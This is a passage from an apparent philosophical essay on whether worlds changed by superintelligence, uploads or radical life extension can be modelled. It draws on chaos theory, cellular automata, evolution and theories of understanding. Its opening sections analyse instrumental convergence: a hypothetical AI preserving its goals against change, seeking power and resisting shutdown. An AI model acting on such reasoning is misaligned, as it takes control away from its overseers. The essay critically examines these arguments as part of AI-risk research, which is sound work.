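Bostrom calls the first step the orthogonality thesis. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates it to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. The third step covers more than survival and resources. A machine that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would expect to make fewer if somebody changed its goal, so it would have a reason to prevent the change. Better technology and a better mind would also help it make paperclips, as they would help with most other projects. This conclusion, known as instrumental convergence, worries people because they use resources that such a machine might want, and because they might try to switch it off.

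*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) compares this to predicting a stranger's behaviour from the assumption that most people want wealth and health. We know what most people want because we have met many of them, but we have no such experience with superintelligences. The word "most" in the fourth step therefore needs other support.

### Easy and hard predictions

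Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a forecast of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish easy predictions, such as that an ice cube will melt in hot water, from hard or impossible ones, such as where one of its molecules will end up. They think it has often been fairly easy to foresee that people would eventually do something that physics allows, such as travel to the Moon, but much harder to foresee when. They don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how events will unfold, but they regard human extinction as an easy prediction if anyone builds it with anything like present methods.

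The ice melts because, at that temperature, nearly all the possible arrangements of its molecules are liquid. For the comparison to hold, nearly all the goals a superintelligence might have must lead to human extinction. How easy the prediction is therefore depends on how strong the shared-means argument is.

An example from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* helps explain why goals are the difficult part. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* considers systems trained to predict the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky. All the good ones will predict blue, grey or darkness, and never plaid, because they have to match the same sky. If the orthogonality thesis is true, nothing comparable makes capable agents want the same things.

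### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test whether most goals lead agents to the same means. He begins with the gap between the third step and the fourth. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If a superintelligence wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve its mind would delay the delivery.

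Gallow then imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows. He gives each possible history of the world a random number for how well it satisfies her desires. No history is more likely than another to satisfy her, and learning how much she values one history doesn't help predict how much she values any other. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected value, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how probable each history is if she performs that act. Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either.

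He does find three tendencies. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results, because the value of an act that might lead to many different histories is an average of good and bad ones, so such an act is less often the best.

She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between a and b, or adopt new ones that will make her choose a. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible outcomes, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times in three.

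Finally, an agent tends to choose actions that leave her more options later. If she can take one prize today or wait and pick any of nine others, her favourite will be among the nine in nine cases out of ten, so she will usually wait.

Gallow denies that these tendencies amount to a drive for survival or power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. He also warns that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

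### Whole plans and first steps

A reader of Gallow's online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that it compared whole plans when the important question is how plans begin. For example, a traveller has ten days to reach one of a hundred milestones, a mile apart, and we don't know which one he wants. He can walk a mile a day, or spend the first day building a cart and then cover up to ten miles a day. He can get to milestone 10 on foot, or milestone 90 with the cart. "Walk to 7" and "build a cart and ride to 63" are equally likely to suit him, much as Gallow's theorem says. But he needs the cart for 80 of the 100 milestones, so we should bet that he will build it.

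Gallow replied that in such cases more plans begin by seeking power than not, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect was stronger. He could also have pointed out that the traveller cares only about where he ends up, whereas Sia can care about anything in the history of the world, including whether she ever builds a cart. When the value of each history is independent of all the others, building the cart is the better bet only if more histories follow from it than from walking.

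Other readers therefore criticised the assumption of independence. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably value the same world with 1,001 about equally. If similar worlds have similar values, an agent usually has to change the world a lot to improve it much, which favours carts and most of Bostrom's list.

One reader thought the whole idea of a random goal was arbitrary, and that the only probabilities worth using are those of the goals that real training methods produce. This seems to me the kind of criticism that

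 matters most, because it applies to both sides. Nobody can learn what a trained machine will want by surveying every possible mind, whether the survey suggests danger or safety. Gallow likewise concludes that people need more careful empirical work on what desires future systems are likely to have.

### When power is predictable

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the shared-means argument with an exact definition of power. He describes an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from it. One position gives more power than another if its set contains all of the other's distributions and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and is almost certain to do so if that position extends its options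 in every direction.

Survival usually counts as power on this definition, because a dead agent has only one distribution left, and it could normally have had that one by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information never reduces an agent's power, since the agent can always ignore it.

Tarsney acknowledges that these results might seem trivial. Gallow had already complained that power without costs is valuable only in the sense that birthday candles without costs are. The larger problem is that one real option rarely offers everything another does. A year spent making money rules out things that a year spent on science would have allowed, and vice versa. Tarsney proves that no shared means can rank every pair of options. Without some knowledge of an agent's goals, a forecaster often can't say which option is more powerful.

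He thinks the argument is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option that any other position offers, so an agent with almost any goal would have reason to seek that power. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the end is easier to foresee than the path. But it supports their view only if such an opportunity arises, which depends on the path.

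### Agents that don't maximise

Gallow and Tarsney both assume an agent that maximises expected value. Tarsney doubts the usual argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must behave this way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the picture of an optimiser whose one overriding goal determines everything else. It argues that having many values keeps an intelligent agent adaptable in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would keep them. The theorems could still apply to an agent with many values if it weighed them all on one scale and maximised the total. An agent without a stable scale would be harder to predict. It might want money and safety, as people do, but at some point lose interest in getting more.

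Critics also dispute goal preservation, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine that judges each act by its present goal would still count the lost paperclips against changing that goal. The forecast that machines will preserve their goals could therefore be right about such a machine.

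Nate Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous form of convergence.

### Several agents at once

Knowing what agents want is less useful when they are evenly matched. Two chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a spectator who knows that both want to win still can't predict the winner. With many agents, the result may be one that none of them wanted. For example, fishing fleets can deplete a fishery this year even though they all want good catches next year. Economists can sometimes predict such results, but they have to work out how the agents' choices interact, because knowing what the cleverest agent wants isn't enough. Hanson has used economics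 to model a world of copied minds.

### Whether "it will get what it wants" is informative

If people know only that a machine will get what it wants, and they infer what it wanted from what happened, any outcome confirms their forecast, so it predicts nothing. Yudkowsky's forecast about Kasparov avoids this problem because the rules of chess define a win before the game begins.

People with plans of their own can still learn something from the forecast. If an excellent driver won't reveal the destination, the passenger can't predict where the car will stop, but can expect that it won't run out of petrol and that a closed road won't end the trip. If the passenger wants to go somewhere else, the driver will probably prevail. The driver's skill gives no clue to whether the two destinations conflict, which is what the passenger would most like to know. Even these modest predictions count against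 the strong form of Vinge's unknowability claim, though they do little to weaken the mild form.

Forecasters would know more about what some future minds want than about what others want. An uploaded person would begin with the original person's desires, and people who lived for centuries would begin with ordinary human ones, though both might change. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans knew that it was trying to win. If training gave a machine goals that its makers didn't intend, people would have to discover those goals by examining and testing the machine, which they can't do before it exists.

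## Whether obeying physical law makes a system modelable

A spectator who knows that Kasparov wants to win can forecast the result without knowing anything about the atoms in his brain. The argument from physical law starts with the atoms instead. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Everything obeys physical law, including any technology that people will ever build.
2. Someone with enough data and computing power could calculate the future of anything that obeys physical law.
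3. So people can model a world changed by radical technologies.

Predicting a system from physical law might take far more data and computing power than anyone will ever have. A calculation that followed every atom also wouldn't count as a model, because it would be no simpler than the world it described.

### Laplace's calculator

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of the idea that the universe is calculable in 1814. He imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one moment, and could do any calculation. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for this intellect.

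Laplace probably expected too much of the laws. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, they give only probabilities for some events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. The intellect would also have to be outside the universe, because a predictor inside it would face Popper's problem of self-prediction. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), adding more intellects and a supervisor to choose among them wouldn't help, because the group as a whole would have the same problem.

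Modellers can accept these limits, since few of them hope to predict everything. Chaos is a more practical problem because it can ruin even a forecast of a single number.

### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that a detailed forecast soon becomes useless, even if the system follows an exact rule. The logistic map is a simple example. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result, and so on. Starting from 0.3, the first four steps give 0.84, 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022, and the tenth gives 0.043. Starting from 0.301, the tenth step gives 0.620.

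It is easier to see why if we write x as sin²θ. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so each step doubles the angle θ, along with any error in it. The error in x also doubles on average. After 33 steps, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ has grown to about 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.86, which is most of the range that x can cover. Squaring the precision, so that the first error is only 10⁻²⁰, buys just 33 more steps. A forecast of a thousand steps would require the starting value to about 300 decimal places, and the most precise measurements in physics give fewer than twenty.

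How much this matters depends on how long the errors take to double. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules, whose individual paths nobody could predict beyond a few collisions, or less than a billionth of a second. Small errors in a weather forecast double within a few days, which limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks. Errors in predicting the planets' orbits take millions of years to grow much, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

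Chaos often leaves averages predictable. For almost any starting value, the logistic map gives numbers below 0.25 a third of the time, between 0.25 and 0.75 a third of the time, and above 0.75 the rest of the time. An office has a steady temperature, although nobody can follow its molecules. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but they can be confident that July will be warmer than January. Climate scientists can also predict, without forecasting individual storms, that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet, because it slows the loss of heat to space. They don't know how much fuel people will burn, so they run their models for several levels of future emissions, and each prediction is conditional on the level chosen.

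Averages can change if the rule behind them changes. If we replace the 4 in the logistic map with 3.2, the sequence settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. We could work this out from the rule and the new number, but statistics from the old sequence alone would badly mislead us. A transformative technology might change a society as much as that, so a model of the society needs some account of why the old averages held.

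### Processes without a shortcut

Forecasts of a chaotic system fail when forecasters can't measure its starting point precisely enough. But a computer given enough digits of the starting angle θ can calculate the thousandth step of the logistic map without calculating the steps before it, because x is then sin²(2¹⁰⁰⁰θ). The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks that many processes in nature are computationally irreducible, meaning that they allow no such shortcut even for someone who knows the starting point perfectly.

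Wolfram studied this with cellular automata, mainly rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own and its two neighbours' colours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. If we write 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows like this:

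1
11
111
1101
11111
110001

Longer rows produce patterns that travel along them and collide in complicated ways. Rule 110 is Turing complete, so a shortcut that worked for every starting row would also work for every computer program, and computer scientists have proved that no such shortcut exists.

Wolfram suggested that complex systems are so hard to model because they involve irreducible processes. If he is right, scientists may have to run simulations instead of looking for equations they can solve. That would make it harder to study a changed world before it arrived. A simulation has to start from a description of that world, and it might take at least as long to run as the real events would take to happen.

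### Making the cells bigger

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replied that this conclusion assumes people want to predict every detail, when they usually want only a rough or average description. So the physicists tested whether Wolfram's automata become predictable after coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only averages or large features.

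They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell, whose colour depended on the pattern in the block. Then they looked for a new rule for the coarse cells. They accepted it only if two procedures always gave the same result: running the original automaton for N steps and then coarse-graining, or coarse-graining first and then running the new rule for one step. In symbols,

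P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a))

where a is any starting row, f is the original rule, P is the coarse-graining and g is the new rule. This is a strict test, because the two sides must match exactly for every starting row.

The cellular automaton rule 146 produces rows that look random, but it can be predicted at a coarser scale. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and treated each group as one coarse cell, which was black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. Solid stretches of black coarse cells therefore shrink steadily from both ends, and it is easy to predict when they will vanish.

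The search succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules of every degree of complexity. It failed for rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and for versions of them with left and right or black and white swapped. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether these sixteen rules can't be coarse-grained or whether their computers were too slow to find a block size that works.

The lost detail made a great deal of difference to the automaton's long-term behaviour in some cases and none in others. The coarse version of rule 146 is predictable because it leaves out the features that nobody can predict. A small change to a row under rule 146 can spread over an ever wider region, but if the change doesn't create or remove an all-black group of three, the coarse picture stays exactly the same.

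The information left after coarse-graining may not be worth knowing. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. They found a predictable version of it by making a coarse cell black only where five cells form the pattern 01010. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so it can appear only in the starting row, and all the coarse cells are white from then on. The forecast is always right, but it predicts only that 01010 will not reappear.

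*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) continues this work with better examples. One is a Turing-complete automaton with fourteen colours, designed by other researchers who left part of its rule open. When the gaps are filled suitably, it has a coarse version in which nothing ever changes. This version correctly predicts that three kinds of structure will last, and ignores the complicated activity around them. Another example is rule 184, a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the space ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each pair gives a three-colour automaton that shows where the road is empty, where cars move freely and where there are jams, without tracking individual cars.

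Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that nearly all automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale. They have numerical evidence for this but no proof. The rule for a big block of cells takes an enormous table to write out, but a short program can generate that table from the original rule, so it has much more structure than a random table of the same size. With blocks of two cells, they could coarse-grain about a third of the 256 rules, compared with about one in 16 million random four-colour automata.

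*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) applies the result to economies and societies, and concludes that a predictive theory may "simply depend" on finding the right level of description. "Simply" is optimistic, because Israeli and Goldenfeld knew the exact rule of each automaton and had a computer try out possible descriptions, whereas economists know no such rule. But economists would be happy with a roughly correct description, which is much easier to find than an exact one. The result does refute the argument that an irreducible process must be unpredictable in every respect, though it doesn't guarantee that a coarse description will answer the question somebody wants answered.

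### Physics without economics

Finding a coarse description means deciding what to keep track of, and physical law gives little help with that. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not imply being able to "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". As the philosopher Margaret Morrison explains, Anderson accepted that all matter, living or not, obeys the same fundamental laws. He denied only that this implies such a reconstruction is possible, a claim he called the constructionist hypothesis.

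One of his examples was ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. The pyramid turns inside out some 30 billion times a second, so on average it points neither way, as physicists would expect from the symmetry of the laws. A sugar molecule is so much bigger that it practically never turns into its mirror image. Sugar made by living things therefore stays lopsided, even though the same laws govern it. Physicists can explain this once they have seen it, but they would have had trouble predicting it from the symmetrical laws alone. Anderson thought each larger scale needed new concepts in the same way, and wrote that "psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry".

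Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, made a related argument in 1974 about the special sciences, meaning all the sciences other than basic physics. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. People have paid one another with shells, coins, banknotes and signatures on cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. A physicist could describe every payment in history atom by atom and have no short way to state the law in physical terms. So Laplace's intellect might foresee every payment without noticing what they had in common.

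Economists never derived their theories from the physics of brains, so those theories might still work if some buyers and sellers were uploaded minds running on computers. But Fodor stressed that the laws of special sciences such as economics have exceptions. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, holds when the authorities make people accept good and bad coins at the same value. If sellers can refuse the bad coins, the good ones can drive them out instead. Identifying that exception takes economics, and a world of copied minds could contain others that no economist has had reason to look for.

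### Possibilities that nobody can list

Anderson and Fodor allow that somebody might find the right concepts in time. Two mathematicians and a theoretical biologist, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), deny this for anything that evolves. Their paper, *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, makes the strongest objection to modelling.

Before physicists can calculate anything about a system, they choose the variables that describe it. For a ball on a billiard table, these are its position and momentum. All the possible combinations of their values make up the phase space, and the laws of physics determine how the ball's state moves through it. Physicists can also handle systems in which the number of particles changes, because they know in advance what kinds of particle might appear.

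Longo and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for evolution. Natural selection acts on what the parts of an organism do for it, so the variables that matter are functions such as hearing or staying afloat, and evolution keeps adding new ones. Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets a fish stay at one depth without sinking or rising. It evolved from the lungs of early fish. Water got into some of these lungs, leaving sacs of air and water that could serve a new function. Similarly, jaw bones of early vertebrates became the bones of the middle ear, and some bacteria swim with a flagellum built from proteins that once had unrelated functions.

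Once the swim bladder existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside it. Selection favoured the bladder only because it helped the fish, but the bladder also opened a new path for evolution. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm but does not cause it. They argue that nobody could list all the new uses that parts of the human body might acquire in the next three million years, because nobody can list all the environments in which people might live, or know when the list was complete. We therefore know neither what will happen nor what can happen.

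Not knowing which results are possible is a deeper kind of ignorance than not knowing how a die will land. With a die, we know the six possible results and can give each a probability. *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) argues that nobody can assign probabilities without a list of the possible results. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) gives the technological example of an engine block that serves as a paperweight and can also crack coconuts. Nobody could deduce one of these uses from the other.

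### What the critics answered

Longo and colleagues extend their conclusion to economic and cultural evolution. Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2015), in *Economics for a creative world*, develop it for economics and describe their main result as negative. Several economists published comments. Witt (2014), in *Causality and regularity in a 'creative world'*, objected to the claim that innovations have no causes and argued that law-like hypotheses apply to novelty too. In their reply, Koppl and colleagues agree that cause and effect still operate in an economy. But they maintain that the success of the mainframe computer enabled the personal computer without causing it, and that the personal computer likewise enabled word processing, which led to the web and to selling on it. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "cause", which matters less to a forecaster than whether anyone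 could have predicted the web.

Another commentator, Pavel Pelikan, suggested that causes might work by making some results more probable than others. Koppl and colleagues answered that this again requires a list of possible results, so nobody can generally define the probabilities "unless possible events are described only in very general terms". That exception is large, because coarse-graining produces such descriptions. Nobody in 1960 could have listed the future uses of computers, but someone could sensibly have given odds that computers would become cheaper and that offices would buy more of them.

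We can even estimate how likely an unlisted event is. In 1953 the intelligence explosion theorist I. J. Good published a method for this, which he credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 beetles, and 50 of them belong to species that turned up only once. The chance that the next beetle will belong to a species not yet caught is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. The naturalist doesn't need a list of the missing species. The method assumes that the next beetle comes from the same place as the others, so it would fail for someone who had just moved to another continent.

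A referee for a later paper by Kauffman and Roli, *The World Is Not a Theorem*, raised a more basic objection. The positions and motions of all the molecules in an organism would seem to provide a phase space, even if it is far too big for anyone to use, so the referee asked whether the obstacle lies in our knowledge or in the world. Kauffman and Roli replied that it lies in the world, "because possibilities are ontological", meaning that they are part of what exists. That is more an assertion than an argument. A complete list of molecular arrangements would include every fish with a swim bladder, although nobody reading the list would recognise one. So the examples are much better evidence that we can't name the useful variables in advance than that physics leaves the outcome open.

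Kauffman's later paper *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) makes the still stronger claim that nobody can use mathematics based on set theory, which covers nearly all mathematics, to deduce how life will evolve. Its reason is that, by an axiom of set theory, two sets are equal only if they have the same members, and we can't list all the uses of a thing. But the axiom doesn't require anybody to be able to list a set's members, and mathematicians often work with sets that no procedure could list, such as the set of all computer programs that never stop. Biologists also use ordinary mathematics to predict how fast a known mutation will spread through a population.

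### From swim bladders to machines

The argument about unlisted uses applies quite well to technology. When physicists built the first laser in 1960, people joked that it was a solution looking for a problem, and nobody listed supermarket checkouts or eye surgery as future uses. A new use can also create opportunities for further inventions, just as the swim bladder created an opportunity for the worm.

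But inventors, unlike evolution, have purposes. People have long been trying to slow ageing, whereas no fish was trying to grow a swim bladder. So the main function of each of the four technologies is already on the list, as television's was, and only the later uses are missing. Even evolution partly repeats itself. Longo and colleagues mention that octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved very similar eyes, each with a lens that focuses light like a camera's. Optics allows only a few good ways to form a sharp image, so a biologist who had never seen an octopus might have guessed what its eyes were like, but not that it would change colour to match the seabed. Physical limits on energy and signals likewise apply to uses nobody has thought of.

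Obeying physical law is therefore not enough to make a future modelable. People also need a coarse description that answers their question and stays true while other things change, and they can sometimes find one without knowing the underlying laws. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used records of births and deaths from Breslau to calculate what an annuity should cost at each age, although nobody then knew what caused most of the deaths. He needed only death rates that stayed much the same from year to year. Radical life extension would make his calculations useless. The world's population would still grow by births minus deaths, but that rule can't be used to predict how many children people would want if they expected to live for centuries.

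## What counts as understanding a changed world

Someone might know that population grows by births minus deaths, but not how many children ageless people would want. That person understands a little about a world without ageing. People disagree about whether that is enough to call "understanding", partly because they use the word in at least four senses. Understanding a changed world can mean forecasting what will happen, explaining why it happens, knowing what would change if somebody acted, or knowing what it is like to live there.

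In an imagined society, people of 300 are as fit as people of 30, and die only from accidents, violence and the illnesses that also kill the young. A forecaster might try to predict whether its people will still marry for life. A historian might find that young lawyers there wait a century to become judges because the old judges never leave. A reformer would want to know how to shorten the wait. If the highest court had nine judges serving evenly spaced terms of 18 years, a seat would fall vacant at least every two years, however long people lived. All three could do their work without knowing how it feels to have been married for 250 years.

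People often understand something in one of these senses but not the others. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years without knowing what caused it. Geologists can explain why earthquakes happen where they do, but can't predict when the next large one will happen. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but changing the reading wouldn't prevent the storm. An obstetrician who has never given birth may forecast, explain and manage a labour better than the patient can, but only the patient knows what it is like.

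### The novelist and the economist

Several people in the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity noticed that "understand" was ambiguous. Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and he used his impossibility results to answer the charge of unpredictability. But he added that understanding social and political institutions, which he thought very hard to forecast, does not necessarily mean being able to predict them.

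Nick Bostrom made the opposite point, that people can sometimes predict what they can't imagine, such as life in his pleasure-filled universe. He agreed with Vinge that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, because their experiences might be unimaginable. But he denied that this would stop ordinary humans from usefully predicting much of what posthumans do.

In a post to the Extropians mailing list, Damien Sullivan imagined people linking their brains directly until separate individuals dissolved into a pool of thinking abilities. A science-fiction writer could not set a story there, which would make it a singularity in Vinge's most basic sense, but an economist might notice only a modest rise in national income. Vinge had started from the difficulties of novelists, who need to know what their characters feel and intend, whereas economists can often work with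 prices and quantities. Both of Sullivan's observers could be right, but the economist's figures would omit nearly everything that someone deciding whether to join the pool would want to know.

### Butterflies, dodos and horizons

Hal Finney examined the comparison with animals more carefully than Vinge had. Insects probably have no understanding, as Hanson argued of goldfish, but Finney found that their behaviour contains a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Finney then asked whether this model works for humans, judged only by the things it covers.

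Finney thought a butterfly's simple view of people worked reasonably well. The butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is correct, though limited, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around humans without predicting anything more about us. Finney concluded that we might likewise reach some simple, true conclusions about minds whose thoughts were far beyond us.

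His examples are all animals that survived. Dodos, which had no large predators on Mauritius, showed little fear of the sailors who began landing there in 1598, and were extinct within about a century. Even a good rule can miss an indirect danger. A monarch butterfly may dodge every net and still lose its young because a farmer has sprayed the milkweed, the only plant its caterpillars eat. Its model covers large moving animals but not the link between people and missing milkweed. People are better off because they can wonder what their models leave out, but they may not think of the right thing.

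Alexander Chislenko, a software researcher who also took part in the debate, preferred the term "concept horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon belongs to an observer, can be approached from many directions and moves away as the observer advances. He thought the horizon had already arrived for most people, because nobody had a relevant model of how ideas and technology were shaping modern society. Michael Lorrey argued similarly on the mailing list that people would never reach the singularity, because each increase in their intelligence would let them see further ahead.

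A concept horizon, the limit of what we can describe, is different from a prediction horizon, the limit of what we can forecast. Newton lacked the concepts to describe an iPhone but could have predicted how it would fall. Meteorologists can describe next month's rain but can't forecast it. In the ageless society, "retirement" and "the older generation" might stop being useful ideas. We can foresee that, but we can't name the ideas that would replace them. Someone who grew up in that society would find those ideas ordinary, but there would be later ideas they couldn't name either.

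### Seeing what follows without calculating

Chislenko also distrusted projections that had no mechanism behind them. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He thought a qualitative understanding of how development works mattered much more than such projections.

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a test for this kind of understanding in 2005, and de Regt later developed it in a book. In his wording, given in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. De Regt and Dieks's standard example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Heating the gas makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the container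 walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Anyone who can reason like this has grasped the theory, even if they couldn't calculate the pressure.

To try the test on the ageless society, suppose the theory is that a person's risk of dying no longer rises with age. Then there is no usual age at death, and a few people live far longer than the rest. Families contain many living generations. An insurer who promises someone an income for life can't count on the payments ending at around 90. Jobs that people may keep for life rarely fall vacant. We can reach all these conclusions without arithmetic, and they would be useful to someone drafting laws for such a society.

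De Regt and Dieks hold that a theory's intelligibility depends on the skills of the people using it. Christiaan Huygens thought Newton's idea of attraction across empty space absurd, but physicists a few generations later reasoned with it easily. A theory that nobody finds intelligible today may therefore become intelligible to people with more practice. This gives some support to the view that humans could eventually follow any explanation, though practice might not be enough for every theory.

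In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt describes understanding as the skill of using a theory to predict how something will behave. This can be reconciled with Nielsen's view that understanding is possible without predictability if the two mean different things by prediction. De Regt may mean conditional and qualitative predictions, whereas Nielsen was thinking of forecasts of what institutions will actually do. For example, geologists can predict that aftershocks will follow the next great earthquake and become less frequent, even though they can't give its date.

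De Regt also requires an explanation to fit the evidence and be free of contradictions. The reviewer objects that a just-so story, an explanation made up to suit the facts, could pass all these tests. The danger is greater for a society that doesn't exist yet. One person may argue that ageless people would be timid, because they could lose a thousand years of life in a fatal accident. Another may argue that they would take up dangerous sports out of boredom. Both arguments are easy to follow, and there are no ageless people to test them against. Evidence from existing people could help a little, for example on whether they take fewer risks when they expect to live longer, but extending it from 90 years to a thousand would still be a guess.

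### Useful falsehoods

A model of the ageless society would contain falsehoods. It might give everyone the same risk of death each year, although mountaineers would face a higher risk than librarians. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that such falsehoods can contribute to understanding. Physicists understand real gases partly through the model of an ideal gas, whose molecules have no size and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but the model shows a pattern that real gases share but that their individual details hide. Likewise, giving everyone the same risk of death makes it easier to see the effects of ending ageing alone.

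Spagnesi, in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, adds that many of these falsehoods are central to their models and that scientists have no alternative to them. Rice (2021), in *Understanding realism*, accepts that the best scientific models are inaccurate throughout, but argues that people can use them strategically to gain accurate understanding. A pension planner has good reason to side with Rice, because the planner can tolerate a false assumption about librarians but needs the conclusion that payments would have no usual end to be true.

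Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas model. The model works well for thin, warm gases and badly for gases about to turn liquid. Nobody can yet check a model of an ageless society this way. Treating librarians and mountaineers alike probably adds little error, but assuming that people will go on wanting two children each might add a great deal, and only experience would show how much.

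### What nobody can know before living it

None of this shows how an ageless life would feel. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know in advance how some experiences will feel, and that this makes it hard to decide whether to have them.

Some of Paul's examples are ordinary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions durian, a fruit that people describe as smelling of dead rats and as something one either loves or hates. Someone who has never tasted it can't tell from these reports what it tastes like or whether they will like it. In a 2025 interview on tim.blog, Paul compares such an experience to seeing red for the first time and finding that words had not conveyed everything. This recalls Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to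 learn something. Jackson originally concluded that not everything is physical. Other philosophers reply that Mary only gains new abilities, such as imagining red. On either view, complete knowledge of physics would not have told her what red looks like, so a technology can obey physical law and still leave people without knowing what it will be like to experience.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes who they are, for instance by changing what they care about most. A transformative experience does both. Her main example is becoming a parent, but her 2014 book opens with a choice about whether to become a vampire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains why such choices are difficult for decision theory. An act's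 expected value depends on how probable and how good each possible outcome is, and the value of an experience depends heavily on what it is like. If people can't know that beforehand, they can't work out the expected value, even if they know the probabilities. If the experience changes their preferences, they also have to decide whether to judge its value by the old preferences or the new ones.

A treatment that stopped ageing would change people's lives gradually. Nobody aged 40 knows what it is like to be 400, but people who could stop the treatment whenever they liked would only ever have to decide about the next few years, which would probably resemble the last few. The changes could still add up until, at 400, someone wanted things that would have appalled them at 40. Uploading a mind would be more abrupt, and nobody could go back if scanning destroyed the brain.

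### Borrowed experience

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about an experience before having it. Someone who has brought up a much younger brother knows something about being a parent, and someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a fair guess about a yellow one. Others think a person with a good enough imagination could work up gradually from babysitting to what parenthood is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these replies are weakest for people who gain or lose a whole sense. Deaf people who gain hearing through surgery can at least ask others what to expect, but the first people to receive a sense no human had ever had could not.

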